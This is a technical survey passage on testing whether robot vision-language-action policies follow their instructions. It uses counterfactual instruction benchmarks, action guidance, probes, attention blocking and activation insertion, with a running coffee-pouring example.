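The researchers ran each task 50 times. The grounding rate is the share of runs in which the robot's gripper touches the object named in the instruction, and the success rate is the share in which it completes the task. If the robot reaches for the blue cup and knocks it over, the run counts towards the grounding rate only. The researchers also computed both rates for the original training task, which shows how often the robot did what it was trained to do in that scene. The table gives averages over the four suites, in percent.

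| Model | Touched named object | Touched old target | Completed new task | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π₀ | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π₀.₅ | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

π₀ completed the old task in 45 percent of runs, so its poor performance without language was not a sign that it follows instructions well.

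A gripper can touch both objects in one run, so the contact figures overlap. On CF-Spatial, π₀ touched the named object in 70.9 percent of runs and the old target in 37.1 percent, so it touched both in at least 8 percent. Completing the old task is stronger evidence than touching the old target, since a robot is unlikely to complete a task by accident.

Fang and colleagues also trained π₀.₅ on a real arm, with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of each alternative. With three identical cups in a row, the dominant task was to pick up the middle one. The robot took the middle cup in 8 of 10 runs when told to take the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to take the right one. With three drinks cans, it went for the wrong one in only 1 of 20 runs with the less familiar instructions. When it had to move a cup before pouring, it chose Coke instead of the requested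 Sprite or Fanta in 5 of 20 runs.

In another scene, the robot had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to put only the apple there, it went on to the banana in 8 of 10 runs. A label also implies where a skill ends, but the shorter instruction usually didn't make the robot stop after the apple.

A policy can also respond to a new instruction with behaviour that fits neither the old task nor the new one. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified 381 runs of π₀.₅ after changes to the instruction or the scene. In 69 percent, the robot followed a behaviour from its demonstrations, usually the scene's original task but sometimes another task or a mixture. It met the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27 percent, and its motion became incoherent in only 4 percent. The 69 percent includes some cases where the old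 behaviour was still acceptable. Without those cases, the share was 87 percent of 291 runs.

To conclude that a policy follows the instruction, a tester therefore has to check that its new behaviour matches the new instruction, not just that its behaviour changed.

### Removing the old target

A robot that fails to fill the blue cup may be unable to recognise or reach it, or it may be drawn to the red cup instead. To distinguish these explanations, Fang and colleagues removed the training target from the CF-Spatial scenes without changing the new instructions. Across three models, the average grounding rate rose from 39.0 to 64.4 percent and the success rate from 20.0 to 40.0 percent.

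The policies could therefore do many of these tasks but usually didn't while the old target was in view, so a lack of motor skill can't fully explain the failures.

Removing one object leaves fewer things to grasp, so a policy that picks up whatever it sees would also touch the newly named object more often. The increase therefore doesn't show that the policies read the object's name. The policies that Vo and colleagues tested behaved much as if they picked up whatever they saw when a table held only one product. An experimenter could check by removing the old target and giving no instruction. If the arm went to the same object as often as before, the name had not guided it there. Removing an unrelated object instead would show how much of the gain comes from a less crowded scene.

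The old target also doesn't account for every failure. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT's grounding rate rose from 6.8 percent but reached only 31.9 percent.

### Choosing a target and starting a grasp

"Fill the blue cup" specifies which cup to fill. "Pour when a cup is under the spout" also specifies whether to pour at all. A policy can use language for the choice of object without using it to decide whether to act, so the two need separate measures. For choosing between objects A and B, the effect of the instruction is

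P(robot takes A | do(instruction names A)) − P(robot takes A | do(instruction names B)).

For starting, it is

P(robot grasps anything | do(valid instruction)) − P(robot grasps anything | do(instruction with no valid target)).

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined both in simulation in *InstructMove*. Every scene in their benchmark must allow at least two plausible actions, only one of which matches the instruction. In the task used here, the robot must pick up one of six objects from different categories. The researchers fine-tuned π₀.₅ and ran it in 100 fixed scenes with five kinds of instruction. "Reach" means the arm came within a set distance of an object, and "lift" means the robot picked it up.

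| Instruction | What counts | Reach (%) | Lift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The named object | 74 | 48 |
| Alternative: names another visible object | The newly named object | 72 | 53 |
| Generic: says only "object" | Any object | 100 | 66 |
| Empty | Any object | 100 | 64 |
| Absent: names an object that isn't there | Any object | 99 | 66 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the instruction affects the choice. A policy that ignored the instruction would behave the same way in both conditions. To reach 74 and 72 percent, it would have to come close to both objects in at least 46 of the 100 scenes.

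In the other three conditions, the robot lifted something in about two thirds of runs. The generic instruction is a weak test, because picking up any of the six objects is a reasonable response to "object". Naming an absent object is a clearer test, and the robot lifted something else in 66 percent of those runs.

Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing these lift rates directly with the normal ones. Runs without a valid target lasted for the full time limit, while normal runs could end as soon as the robot lifted the named object. The normal rates also exclude lifts of the wrong object. The experiment therefore can't give a value for the second formula. But the robot grasped objects without a valid instruction so often that language clearly doesn't control whether a grasp starts.

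The training data are a likely reason for this, as with the policies of Vo and colleagues, because Zhao and colleagues kept only demonstrations that completed the task. A coffee robot trained this way might reliably choose between the red and blue cups but still pour when both are missing.

A correct choice of object doesn't always show that the policy used the whole instruction. In a related test with familiar categories, π₀.₅ failed to reach the named object in 18 of 100 runs, usually lifting a different one. Fifteen of the wrong objects resembled the target in colour, shape or use. For instance, the robot went for a yellow lotion bottle when asked for a "yellow lemon". If the scene contains only a red cup and a blue cup, a tester can't tell whether the policy responds to "blue" and ignores "cup", but adding a blue bowl would reveal this.

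### Separating motor skill from target selection

A model given an instruction can also reach the right object because the object is where it was in training. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* tests for this by holding back combinations of object and place from training. In simulation, SmolVLA learned to grasp an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker on a table with five regions. Each object appeared in three regions during training and in the other two during testing, so every object and region was familiar but the combinations were new.

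| Measure (%) | Combinations seen in training | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grasped the requested object | 44 | 0 |
| Grasped any object | 57 | 31 |
| Ended within 5 cm of the requested object | 100 | 2 |

With familiar combinations, the arm always ended near the right object. Each object could be in any of three regions, so the policy must have used the image as well as the word. But it used the image only to choose among the places it had learned for that object.

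The robot kept part of its motor skill when target selection failed almost completely. It still grasped something in 31 percent of runs with new combinations, down from 57 percent.

In another experiment, the researchers placed the objects anywhere on the table. The robot grasped the requested object in 15 percent of runs with one object and 2 percent with two. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in choosing the target. This can't be the whole explanation, because the arm ended near the requested object in 38 percent of runs with one object and 4 percent with two, whereas choosing at random between two objects would have halved the rate to about 19 percent. The robot also rarely grasped the wrong object, since it grasped anything in only 4 percent of runs with two objects.

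*Seeing Is Not Reaching* combines a new instruction with an object that is no longer in its training position. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA moved to the location of the scene's original task, as if the instruction had not changed. π₀, π₀-FAST and usually π₀.₅ responded to the new instruction, but they moved to where the requested object had stood in training instead of where it was now.

This makes the LIBERO-CF results harder to interpret. If the old target is where the newly named object was in training, the arm could touch it because it is the scene's usual target or because the named object used to be there. A tester can separate these explanations by making sure that the usual target's location, the named object's current location and its location in training all differ.

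### Strengthening the instruction's effect

Fang and colleagues propose a remedy that also provides evidence about the cause. Counterfactual action guidance, or CAG, computes two actions for the same image, one with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

a_CAG = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

With ω = 0 the robot ignores the instruction, and with ω = 1 it acts as usual. Suppose the coffee robot's arm would move 4 cm towards the red cup without an instruction, and 2 cm towards it when told to fill the blue cup on the other side. The instruction shifts the movement by 2 cm, which isn't enough to reverse it. Setting ω = 3 triples the shift, giving 4 + 3 × (2 − 4) = −2, so the arm moves 2 cm towards the blue cup.

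The action without language can come from the same VLA with an empty instruction, or from a separate policy trained on images alone. The table shows the effect on π₀.₅ in LIBERO-CF, with ω = 1.5.

| Version of π₀.₅ | Touched named object (%) | Completed new task (%) | Completed old task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| CAG with an empty instruction | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
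| CAG with an image-only policy | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

The second row is the most informative about the cause because the network's weights are unchanged. If the instruction had no effect on the action, a_with and a_without would be equal, and the formula would return the same action for any ω. So the instruction must already have influenced π₀.₅'s actions, but often too weakly to outweigh the scene.

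OpenVLA-OFT benefited much less, even with ω = 3 and the image-only policy. Guidance reduced its completion of the old task from 78.6 to 41.0 percent of runs, but raised its completion of the new one only from 0.4 to 2.1 percent. In most of the runs where guidance prevented the old task, the robot completed neither task. Fang and colleagues note that guidance can't add a skill the policy lacks, and that setting ω too high makes the movements less accurate.

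On the real arm, the robot stopped after the apple in 7 of 10 runs with CAG, up from 2 without it. CAG helped little with the left-hand cup, where the robot still took the middle cup in 7 of 10 runs.

The formula amplifies every effect of the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* points out that an instruction can both help a policy find the named object in the image and pull the arm towards a remembered place. Amplifying both effects won't necessarily bring the arm closer to the object. The paper also cites Jiang and colleagues, who found that a network can encode which object is the right target while the arm reaches for another one.

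### Training with several instructions per scene

If the scene outweighs the instruction because the demonstrations contain only one task per scene, adding demonstrations of other tasks in the same scene should help. Fang and colleagues found some support for this on the real arm. Without demonstrations of taking the left-hand cup, the robot failed all 10 attempts. It succeeded 4 times with two demonstrations, and 8 times when CAG was also used.

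Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generate such alternatives automatically. They argue that a policy will ignore a label that it doesn't need for predicting the action. The quantity of interest is I(a; ℓ | o), the information that the instruction ℓ gives about the action a once the policy has seen the image o. It is at least

H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o),

where c is a simple command such as "turn left" that describes the action, and H measures uncertainty in bits. If the robot always turns right in a particular corridor, both terms are zero and the instruction provides nothing new. If it turns left, turns right, goes straight or stops equally often, and the instruction always determines which, the expression equals 2 bits. Glossop and colleagues call the connection between this quantity and their method heuristic.

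Their method works in four steps:

1. Divide each recording into simple movements, such as a left turn, and treat the boundaries as decision points.
2. Ask a vision-language model what else the robot could have done at each decision point. It writes a new instruction and a matching simple command.
3. Have a small policy that follows simple commands generate the corresponding actions.
4. Train the VLA on the original recordings and the new endings together.

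If a recording shows a robot turning right into a hallway, the new instruction might be to turn left towards a door. The VLA then learns from the same image paired with two instructions, each with a different action.

Eleven people judged 440 of the generated labels and found about 70 percent of the new instructions correct, along with about 60 percent of the descriptions of the original recordings. Training on the labels still roughly doubled the success rate on real robots, both in navigation and in picking up and placing objects.

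The manipulation results support the proposed cause. With no other objects on the table, the VLA trained with the new instructions and the one trained without them performed about equally well. With other objects present, the VLA trained without the new instructions often wavered between plausible actions, such as placing something in a pot or on a cloth. Because the two had the same architecture, the architecture did not prevent the weaker one from using language.

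CAST teaches the policy to choose between feasible tasks. Its new instructions are supposed to suit the scene, so they don't systematically train the policy to refuse when an object is missing.

### What an instruction test leaves untested

Suppose a cup is always present, and the coffee robot pours in 94 of 100 runs when told "pour when a cup is under the spout" and in 3 of 100 when told "hold the pot still". The instruction changes the pouring rate by 91 percentage points, but the test doesn't show whether pouring depends on the cup. Without the cup, the same policy might still pour in 92 of 100 runs when told to pour. Glossop and colleagues mention the underlying correlation in navigation, where people might ask a robot to go to a door only when one is visible. The word "door" then predicts that a door is there, and a policy can act on the word without checking for a door.

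Changing only the clause after "when" is more informative. With a cup in place, the experimenter could compare "pour when a mug is under the spout" with "pour when a plate is under the spout". A policy that pours equally often for both isn't using the clause. If it pours only for "mug", it may have compared the clause with the scene, or it may have learned that "plate" belongs to other tasks. Putting a plate under the spout would distinguish these explanations, because a policy that compares the clause with the scene should then pour for "plate".

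Policies may not use such details. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, and reports that current VLAs consistently have trouble with the second kind. It suggests that VLAs may use language mainly to identify the task.

To test whether a skill depends on a condition in the world, the experimenter has to keep the instruction the same and change the scene so that the correct action changes too. Chen and colleagues apply this principle to training by adding demonstrations in which one instruction requires different actions in different layouts. On a real robot arm, with the total number of demonstrations fixed, these demonstrations and a matching change to the training procedure raised success with objects in new positions from 3 to 35 out of 40.

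The difference also has to be visible in the policy's camera images. In one early version, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent. For the coffee robot, demonstrations with and without a cup would be similarly confusing if the pot hid the space under the spout from every camera.

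## Which inputs and internal signals control the action

A robot policy usually has inputs besides the instruction, such as camera images, the pose of its hand and sometimes a list of object positions. Information about a condition like "a cup is under the spout" could affect the action through any of them. An experimenter can look for the source by swapping one input at a time, or by reading and altering the network's internal signals. Reading alone isn't enough, because a network can encode the condition without using it to choose the action.

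### Swapping one input at a time

In *VREgo*, Yu (2026) trained a policy to control a simulated robot arm, using demonstrations recorded with a virtual-reality headset. In one task, the arm puts a block on a tray, lets go, and sets a cube on top of the block. The policy receives an image, the position of each object, the hand's pose, and the hand's grasp state (open or closed). It predicts the hand's pose and grasp state for the next 50 steps. The robot carries out 8 of these steps and then calls the policy again.

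The original policy put the block on the tray in 94 of 100 new layouts but completed both moves in 2. In 49 layouts, it set the block down but never released it. To find out why, Yu repeated all 155 calls from one episode with altered inputs. Flipping the grasp-state input flipped the first predicted grasp step in 146 of them. Blanking the image, or redrawing the gripper in it, left the predicted grasp unchanged.

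Of the 155 predictions made with the gripper closed, 144 included a release, always at step 48. But the robot carried out only the first 8 steps of each prediction, during which the hand stood still, so the policy received the same inputs at the next call and again predicted the release 48 steps ahead. In the demonstrations, the person's fingers typically opened about a second after the object touched down, while the hand was motionless, and a policy that receives only the current inputs can't tell how much of that second has passed.

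The label "release when the object is in place" would be false for this skill if it meant that the robot releases whenever the object is in place, because the block was on the tray and the gripper stayed shut. The label could also mean that the robot releases *only* when the object is in place, which these swaps don't test. The object positions were a separate input, so blanking the image didn't remove the block's position from the policy's input. A tester would have to change that position, keep the grasp state the same, and check whether the planned release disappears.

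Blanking the image did shift the predicted hand positions, by 5 to 10 mm on a held-out demonstration. An input can therefore affect where the hand goes without affecting when it opens, so a tester has to measure the behaviour that the label names.

The 155 calls came from a single episode, and many had nearly identical inputs, so they are not 155 independent trials. Yu's later changes to the system further support the explanation. Yu retrained the policy on recordings that left out most of the frames in which the hand stood still and included other edits to the hand's path. The new policy held the block to the end in an average of 5.5 of 100 layouts. This failure disappeared when the robot also carried out each prediction as far as its planned release. These results confirm that the repeated predictions delayed the release, but they don't show that the release depends on the block's position.

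### Testing each phase separately

The object that matters can change during a skill. Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, trained ACT, a policy without language input, to pick up an object and put it in a container. The 100 demonstrations contained no distracting objects. The researchers then added lookalikes and measured each phase only in runs that had completed the phases before it:

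P(success) = P(pick) × P(lift | pick) × P(place | pick, lift).

With three extra objects of the target's colour, the robot grasped the right object in only 39.2 percent of runs. It then lifted the object in 93.8 percent of those runs, and correctly placed 95.5 percent of the objects it lifted. With two extra containers of the right shape, it grasped the right object in 97.5 percent of runs, but correct placement after lifting fell to 33.9 percent. Overall success was therefore about a third in both cases, although the failures occurred mainly at different stages. Chavan and colleagues caution that the difference between colour and shape may be specific to the objects they used.

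For the coffee robot, the pot matters when the gripper closes, but the cup doesn't matter until the pot tilts, so removing the cup and recording only whether the robot picks up the pot doesn't test the pouring label. Success rates for later steps also include only the runs that reached those steps. If the robot picks up the right object mostly in easy layouts, its placing will look better than it is. Testers can avoid this by starting some runs with the pot already in the gripper.

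In a small test of the vision-language-action model π₀.₅, a medical instrument's state determined its correct destination, much as a named condition would. The researchers had trained this version of the policy with a visual cue that marked the destination. The policy chose the correct destination in all 10 trials with the cue, but in only 5 of 10 without it. Even without the cue, it completed all 15 trials of the other steps. It could therefore handle the instrument, but there is little sign that it used the instrument's state to choose the destination.

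Some versions of ACT in the study received a small picture of the target as an extra input. In a separate test with cups, this picture influenced which cup the robot chose. When Chavan and colleagues replaced it with a picture of a distracting cup, the share of runs in which the robot chose that cup rose from 0–1 percent to 35–91 percent.

The researchers also compared the policies' internal states with and without distractors, and describe this evidence as correlational. Choosing between two of the policies by how stable their internal states were would have favored the worse one. Its internal state changed less when distractors appeared (0.0011 against 0.0125 on a distance measure), but it placed the object correctly in only 66.3 percent of the runs that reached the placement phase, compared with 100 percent for the other.

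### Four policies that kept to the old target

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) combine a behavioural test with several ways of looking inside the network. They tested two VLAs, π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. World-action models are robot policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change.

In the simulated LIBERO-Object tasks, the robot has to put a named grocery item in a basket. The researchers changed only the item named in the instruction, replacing it with another one in the same scene. For example, "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" became "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The replacement was always visible and within reach, and the training data included it. They repeated the test with the two VLAs on real robots in six scenes. A trial counts as an attempt if the robot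 clearly approaches an object or tries to handle it.

| Model | Setting | Attempted old target (%) | Attempted new target (%) | Completed old task (%) | Completed new task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | LIBERO-Object | 86.5 | 13.0 | 69.5 | 11.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 96.5 | 1.3 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| FastWAM | LIBERO-Object | 98.3 | 0.5 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA | LIBERO-Object | 96.3 | 1.8 | 84.4 | 1.3 |
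| π₀.₅ | Real robot | 80.8 | 10.8 | 74.2 | 5.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 94.2 | 4.2 | 90.8 | 3.3 |

The results agree with those from LIBERO-CF and extend them to world-action models, so learning to predict the scene didn't make these policies follow the instruction. As with LIBERO-CF, the results don't establish whether the arm moved toward the old target itself or toward a location learned in training.

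One possible explanation is that the policies ignore language altogether. To test this, Jiang and colleagues replaced either the nouns in the instruction with random ones or the whole instruction with a random sentence, and counted how often the robot still completed the original task. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for two groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Model | Object, original | Object, random nouns | Object, random sentence | Goal, original | Goal, random nouns | Goal, random sentence |
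|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 98.2 | 96.6 | 64.9 | 98.0 | 81.5 | 11.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 52.8 | 97.5 | 75.2 | 4.0 |
| FastWAM | 100.0 | 92.6 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 49.0 | 4.8 |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6 | 83.4 | 49.2 | 97.2 | 61.4 | 12.0 |

Language clearly affects what the policy does. In the Goal tasks, replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced success to about 10 percent, the rate expected of a policy that always does the same task. Replacing only the nouns with random ones reduced success less, perhaps because the verbs and the rest of the sentence still narrowed down the task.

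In the Object tasks, random sentences disrupted the old behaviour more than valid requests for a different item did. GR00T N1.7 completed the old task in 52.8 percent of runs with a random sentence, but in 90.9 percent when the instruction named another item in the scene. A familiar kind of sentence seems to have been enough to maintain the old behaviour, whichever item it named. A tester who used only random sentences would find a large effect of language and could wrongly conclude that the robot follows instructions.

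### Reading the action before it is finished

Jiang and colleagues then looked for where in the network a changed instruction starts to affect the action. A deep network transforms its inputs layer by layer, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. The researchers passed the activations after each layer through the network's final output step, which normally comes only after the last layer. This gives a rough estimate of the action at each layer.

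For each model, they recorded the inputs from one successful run. They then repeated every call with different instructions but the same images, robot state and random noise. The difference at a given layer is

D = (1/d) · ‖a_changed − a_original‖²,

where the two vectors are the estimated actions under each instruction and d is the number of values compared. Nouns for objects that weren't in the scene changed the estimates least, the names of other visible objects changed them more, and random sentences generally changed them most.

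D measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose the coffee robot's arm would move 4 cm towards the red cup. If a new instruction to fill the blue cup changes this to either 3 cm or 5 cm, the squared difference is 1, even though moving 5 cm takes the arm further from the blue cup. The measurements show that the instruction reaches the action calculation, but not that it moves the arm towards the named object. The final output step was also not designed for the earlier layers, so the estimates it produces from them are not actions that the robot would carry out.

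### What a probe can recover

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations, while leaving the network itself unchanged. A linear probe gives each possible answer c a score by weighting and adding the activations x, and picks the answer with the highest score:

ĉ = argmax_c (xᵀW + b)_c.

If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information that predicts the property. This doesn't show that the policy uses the information, since the probe's weights W play no part in producing the action.

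Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes on π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7 to identify the object named in the current instruction. The data covered 60 combinations of scene and target in simulation and 36 from the real robots. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on held-out examples, even though the policies usually went for a different object.

This result is weak evidence that the network found the object in the image. The probes read activations averaged over the positions of the instruction's words, and the instructions differed only in the name of the target, so a probe could succeed by recovering that name. The probes also did equally well before the researchers fine-tuned the policies on these tasks. A useful control would train the same probe on the words alone, without the network. If it did just as well, the original result would show only that the network had kept the word.

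The researchers also trained probes to identify the scene from the same activations, again with almost perfect accuracy. This result is more informative for the real robots, because all six scenes had the same six instructions, so the text gave no clue to the scene. Information from the image must therefore have reached the positions of the instruction's words.

Probes can also predict conditions in the world. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained them on activations from all 33 hidden layers of OpenVLA, recorded as it moved bowls in simulation. For each layer, one probe predicted object states, such as on(bowl, plate), and another predicted action states, such as grasped(bowl). Accuracy was above 90 percent in most layers. The researchers had expected object states to appear in earlier layers than action states, but didn't find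 this pattern. They passed the predictions to a symbolic reasoning system to monitor the robot.

A probe's accuracy of 90 percent should be compared with the accuracy of always giving the same answer. Lu and colleagues removed states that were true in less than 1 percent or more than 99 percent of frames, but didn't balance true and false frames for the remaining states. If a state is true in 5 percent of frames, a probe that always outputs "false" is 95 percent accurate. A tester should therefore report the probe's accuracy separately for frames where the state is true and frames where it is false.

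Like a policy, a probe can learn a correlate. Lu and colleagues trained theirs on five successful runs of each of ten tasks. In successful runs, a closed gripper is usually holding the bowl, so a probe for grasped(bowl) might detect only that the gripper is closed. Runs in which the gripper closes on air would separate the two. Similarly, a probe for "cup under spout" trained only on cups on trays may detect only the tray. It needs the same four combinations of cup and tray as the policy.

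### Attention as evidence

Most of these networks process their inputs as tokens, which stand for small pieces of the image, the text or the action. Attention is the mechanism that passes information between tokens. Like saliency maps, attention maps show where a network draws information from, but they don't necessarily explain its output.

Jiang and colleagues measured what share of the input to the action calculation came from the instruction's tokens, accounting for both the attention weights and the size of the information passed along. For π₀.₅, the share was 25.6–27.9 percent on LIBERO, about 1.7 percent on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and 9.7 percent on the real robot. For GR00T N1.7, it was 18.5–23.4 percent on LIBERO, about 12 percent on RoboTwin 2.0, and 13.5 percent on the real robot.

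These shares are a poor measure of dependence, as the behavioural results show. On RoboTwin's standard scenes, a random sentence lowered π₀.₅'s success rate from 72.8 to 48.9 percent, although the instruction's share was only about 1.7 percent. On LIBERO, the share hardly varied between groups of tasks, but a random sentence lowered success by 14 percentage points in the Long tasks and 86 in the Goal tasks. Some of the instruction's influence may pass through image tokens that have already taken in information from the text, and this measure would count that influence as the image's.

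Attention maps have the same limitation. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the tokens for the target's name still attended to the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped it. Jiang and colleagues state that their attention and representation analyses do not establish the cause of the failure. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *VLA-Trace* that the attention of π₀.₅ moved from the stove to the pot during a task to switch on the stove and then put the pot on it. This shift is consistent with following the instruction, but also with repeating a familiar routine and attending to each object in turn.

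### Blocking a path inside the network

A researcher can test whether a network uses some information by changing its activations while it controls the robot. Shi and colleagues did this by blocking attention between groups of tokens. They could stop the action tokens from attending directly to the text or the image, or stop the text and image tokens from attending to each other beforehand. The table shows π₀.₅'s success rates in percent, with 200 runs for each value.

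| What they blocked | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Action from text | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| Action from image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Text and image from each other | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Text and image from each other, and action from text | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |

In the Goal tasks, the instruction apparently reaches π₀.₅'s actions mainly through the image tokens. The model needs the instruction because the scene doesn't indicate which task to do. It still did as well as usual when the action tokens couldn't attend to the text, but success fell to 11.5 percent when the text and image tokens couldn't exchange information.

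A success rate of zero after a block doesn't necessarily mean that the robot lacked the information it needed. On the Long tasks, keeping the text and image apart lowered success from 93.5 percent to zero, but when the researchers also blocked the text from reaching the action tokens, success rose to 71.5 percent. The text tokens must therefore have been disrupting the policy in the condition that scored zero, probably because they were unlike anything the action tokens had received in training.

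The last row shows the results with every route from the instruction to the action blocked. In three of the four groups, they are within 3 points of those Fang and colleagues found when they gave π₀.₅ no instruction, which suggests that the block mainly removed the instruction's influence.

OpenVLA, by contrast, failed every run when its action tokens couldn't attend to the text, but still succeeded in 1 to 44 percent of runs, depending on the group of tasks, when they couldn't attend to the image. However, its text includes a fixed question around the instruction, so its failure without text doesn't show that it needed the instruction itself. When Shi and colleagues blocked only the instruction's tokens in π₀.₅, performance fell by an average of 1.3 points, so most of the drop on the Long tasks seems to come from blocking other text tokens, such as the one for the line break.

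Shi and colleagues describe blocking as a test of necessity under a specific intervention, but it can miss a condition that the network stores in several places. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) split the activations of several VLAs into many features and switched them off one at a time. Depending on the model, this had no effect in 28 to 92 percent of concept-task pairs. They suggest that several features represent the same concept. If switching off one "cup" feature doesn't stop the coffee robot from pouring into a cup, another cup feature may still be active.

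### Inserting activations from another run

The opposite approach inserts activations to see whether they produce the behaviour. Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations while it did task A. They then ran the policy with task B's scene and instruction, and overwrote its activations at each step with the recorded ones. The override rate is how often the resulting actions were closer to task A's than to task B's, excluding near-ties.

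For π₀.₅, the override rate was 99.6 percent across 1,968 runs, and the robot completed task B in 2.6 percent. The override rate was lower in SmolVLA (52.1 percent) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0 percent). Inserting random activations of the same size gave a rate no higher than chance, so the effect depended on what the inserted activations contained.

The result also held on a real robot arm running π₀.₅. With inserted activations from a block-stacking task, the arm carried out that task in all 26 runs, although the instruction was to move a soft toy. With activations from the soft-toy task and an instruction to stack blocks, it switched tasks in 18 of 26 runs. It never switched in the 49 runs without inserted activations.

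Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position and either picked up whatever was there or closed on nothing. They conclude that the policy contains movement programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

The inserted activations were enough to send the arm to the object's old position, but this doesn't establish that the policy normally ignores where the object is. They replaced activations near the end of the part of the network that generates movements. By then, even a policy that located the object perfectly would have turned what it saw into a movement towards a particular place, and replaying that movement would send the arm there again. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the inserted activations depended on when the policy computed them. Without the insertion, the arm went to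 the object's new position.

Many of these VLAs process images and text in one part and generate movements in another. In another experiment, Grant and colleagues removed the instruction and edited the activations at its positions in the first part. This restored the choice of task in four of the five VLAs, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. These activations can therefore select a task, which a probe alone can't show. But the edit worked without an instruction present, so it doesn't show how strongly the same signal affects the choice when the scene suggests another task.

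A probe could identify the type of instruction with over 99 percent accuracy in each vision-language-action model, but π₀.₅ still completed the task in 29 of 30 runs when told *not* to do it.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The table applies these methods to the label "pour when a cup is under the spout".

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only the cup's position in the input changes the pouring | The action depends on that input in the tested scenes | Whether the policy also gets the cup's position from another input |
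| A probe detects the cup | The activations predict whether a cup is present | Whether the probe detects a correlate, and whether the policy uses the information |
| The action tokens attend to the cup | The action calculation takes in information from that part of the image | Whether the pouring would change without the cup |
| Blocking the path from the image stops the pouring | The policy needs that path, or the block disrupted it | Which information in the image mattered |
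| Inserted activations start the pouring | Those activations are enough to produce it | Whether the cup normally produces them |

A more specific internal test would insert activations from one run into a matched run. The experimenter records one run with the cup on the tray and one with the tray empty, keeping the wrist at the same height in both. They copy activations from the run with the cup into the run without it, but only at an early layer and only at the image tokens for the space under the spout. Suppose the arm normally pours onto the empty tray in 6 of 100 runs, but does so in 80 of 100 with the copied activations. The signal from that region would then be enough to start most pours. Copying in the other direction would test whether removing the signal stops them.

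The experimenter also needs to copy activations from a run with a different object in the cup's place, since any object there might have the same effect. The test only makes sense for a policy that behaves differently with and without the cup. Policy B from the worked example poured onto the empty tray in 91 of 100 runs, so there was almost no response to the cup to trace, even if a probe could have detected the cup.

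## Finding conditions the label leaves out

Policy C from the worked example pours into a cup only when the tray is also in place, so the label "pour when a cup is under the spout" leaves out a condition. To find omissions like this, an experimenter keeps the named condition true and changes something else in the scene.

If the policy no longer begins to pour after the experimenter changes something, it responds to that change. If it begins as usual but the pour fails, the change has revealed a condition for success, though the policy may not respond to that condition. Both cases lower the success rate, so anyone who counts only successes can easily confuse these two meanings of "precondition".

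### The open drawer

Having a robot perform one skill after another often reveals conditions that the labels omit. In *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) tested π₀.₅ on 64 ordered pairs of LIBERO-Goal tasks, where the two tasks in each pair involve different objects or parts. The policy succeeded in 98.0 percent of runs when each task began in its usual scene, but in 14.2 percent when a task directly followed another.

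In one pair, the robot opens the middle drawer of a cabinet and then pushes a plate to the front of the stove. The label "push the plate to the front of the stove" doesn't mention a drawer, but the robot failed all 10 attempts with the drawer open.

The first skill leaves the arm in a new posture, changes the camera image and changes the objects themselves. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues saved the simulator's state at ten handoffs per pair, 640 in total. They then ran the second skill from each saved state after three different resets, with the same random noise in the policy each time:

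- They returned the arm to its home position, which removes any problem of posture.
- They returned the arm and also erased leftover objects from the camera image. The objects remained solid, so the arm could still hit them. This removes any problem of sight.
- They returned the arm and put the leftover objects back where they had been, which in this pair means closing the drawer. This removes any physical obstruction.

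| Reset | Plate pushed to the stove | Success, all 640 handoffs (%) | Arm hit a leftover object, all handoffs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm home | 0 of 10 | 82.8 | 17.8 |
| Arm home, drawer erased from the image | 0 of 10 | 84.5 | 17.0 |
| Arm home, drawer closed | 10 of 10 | 92.8 | 2.0 |

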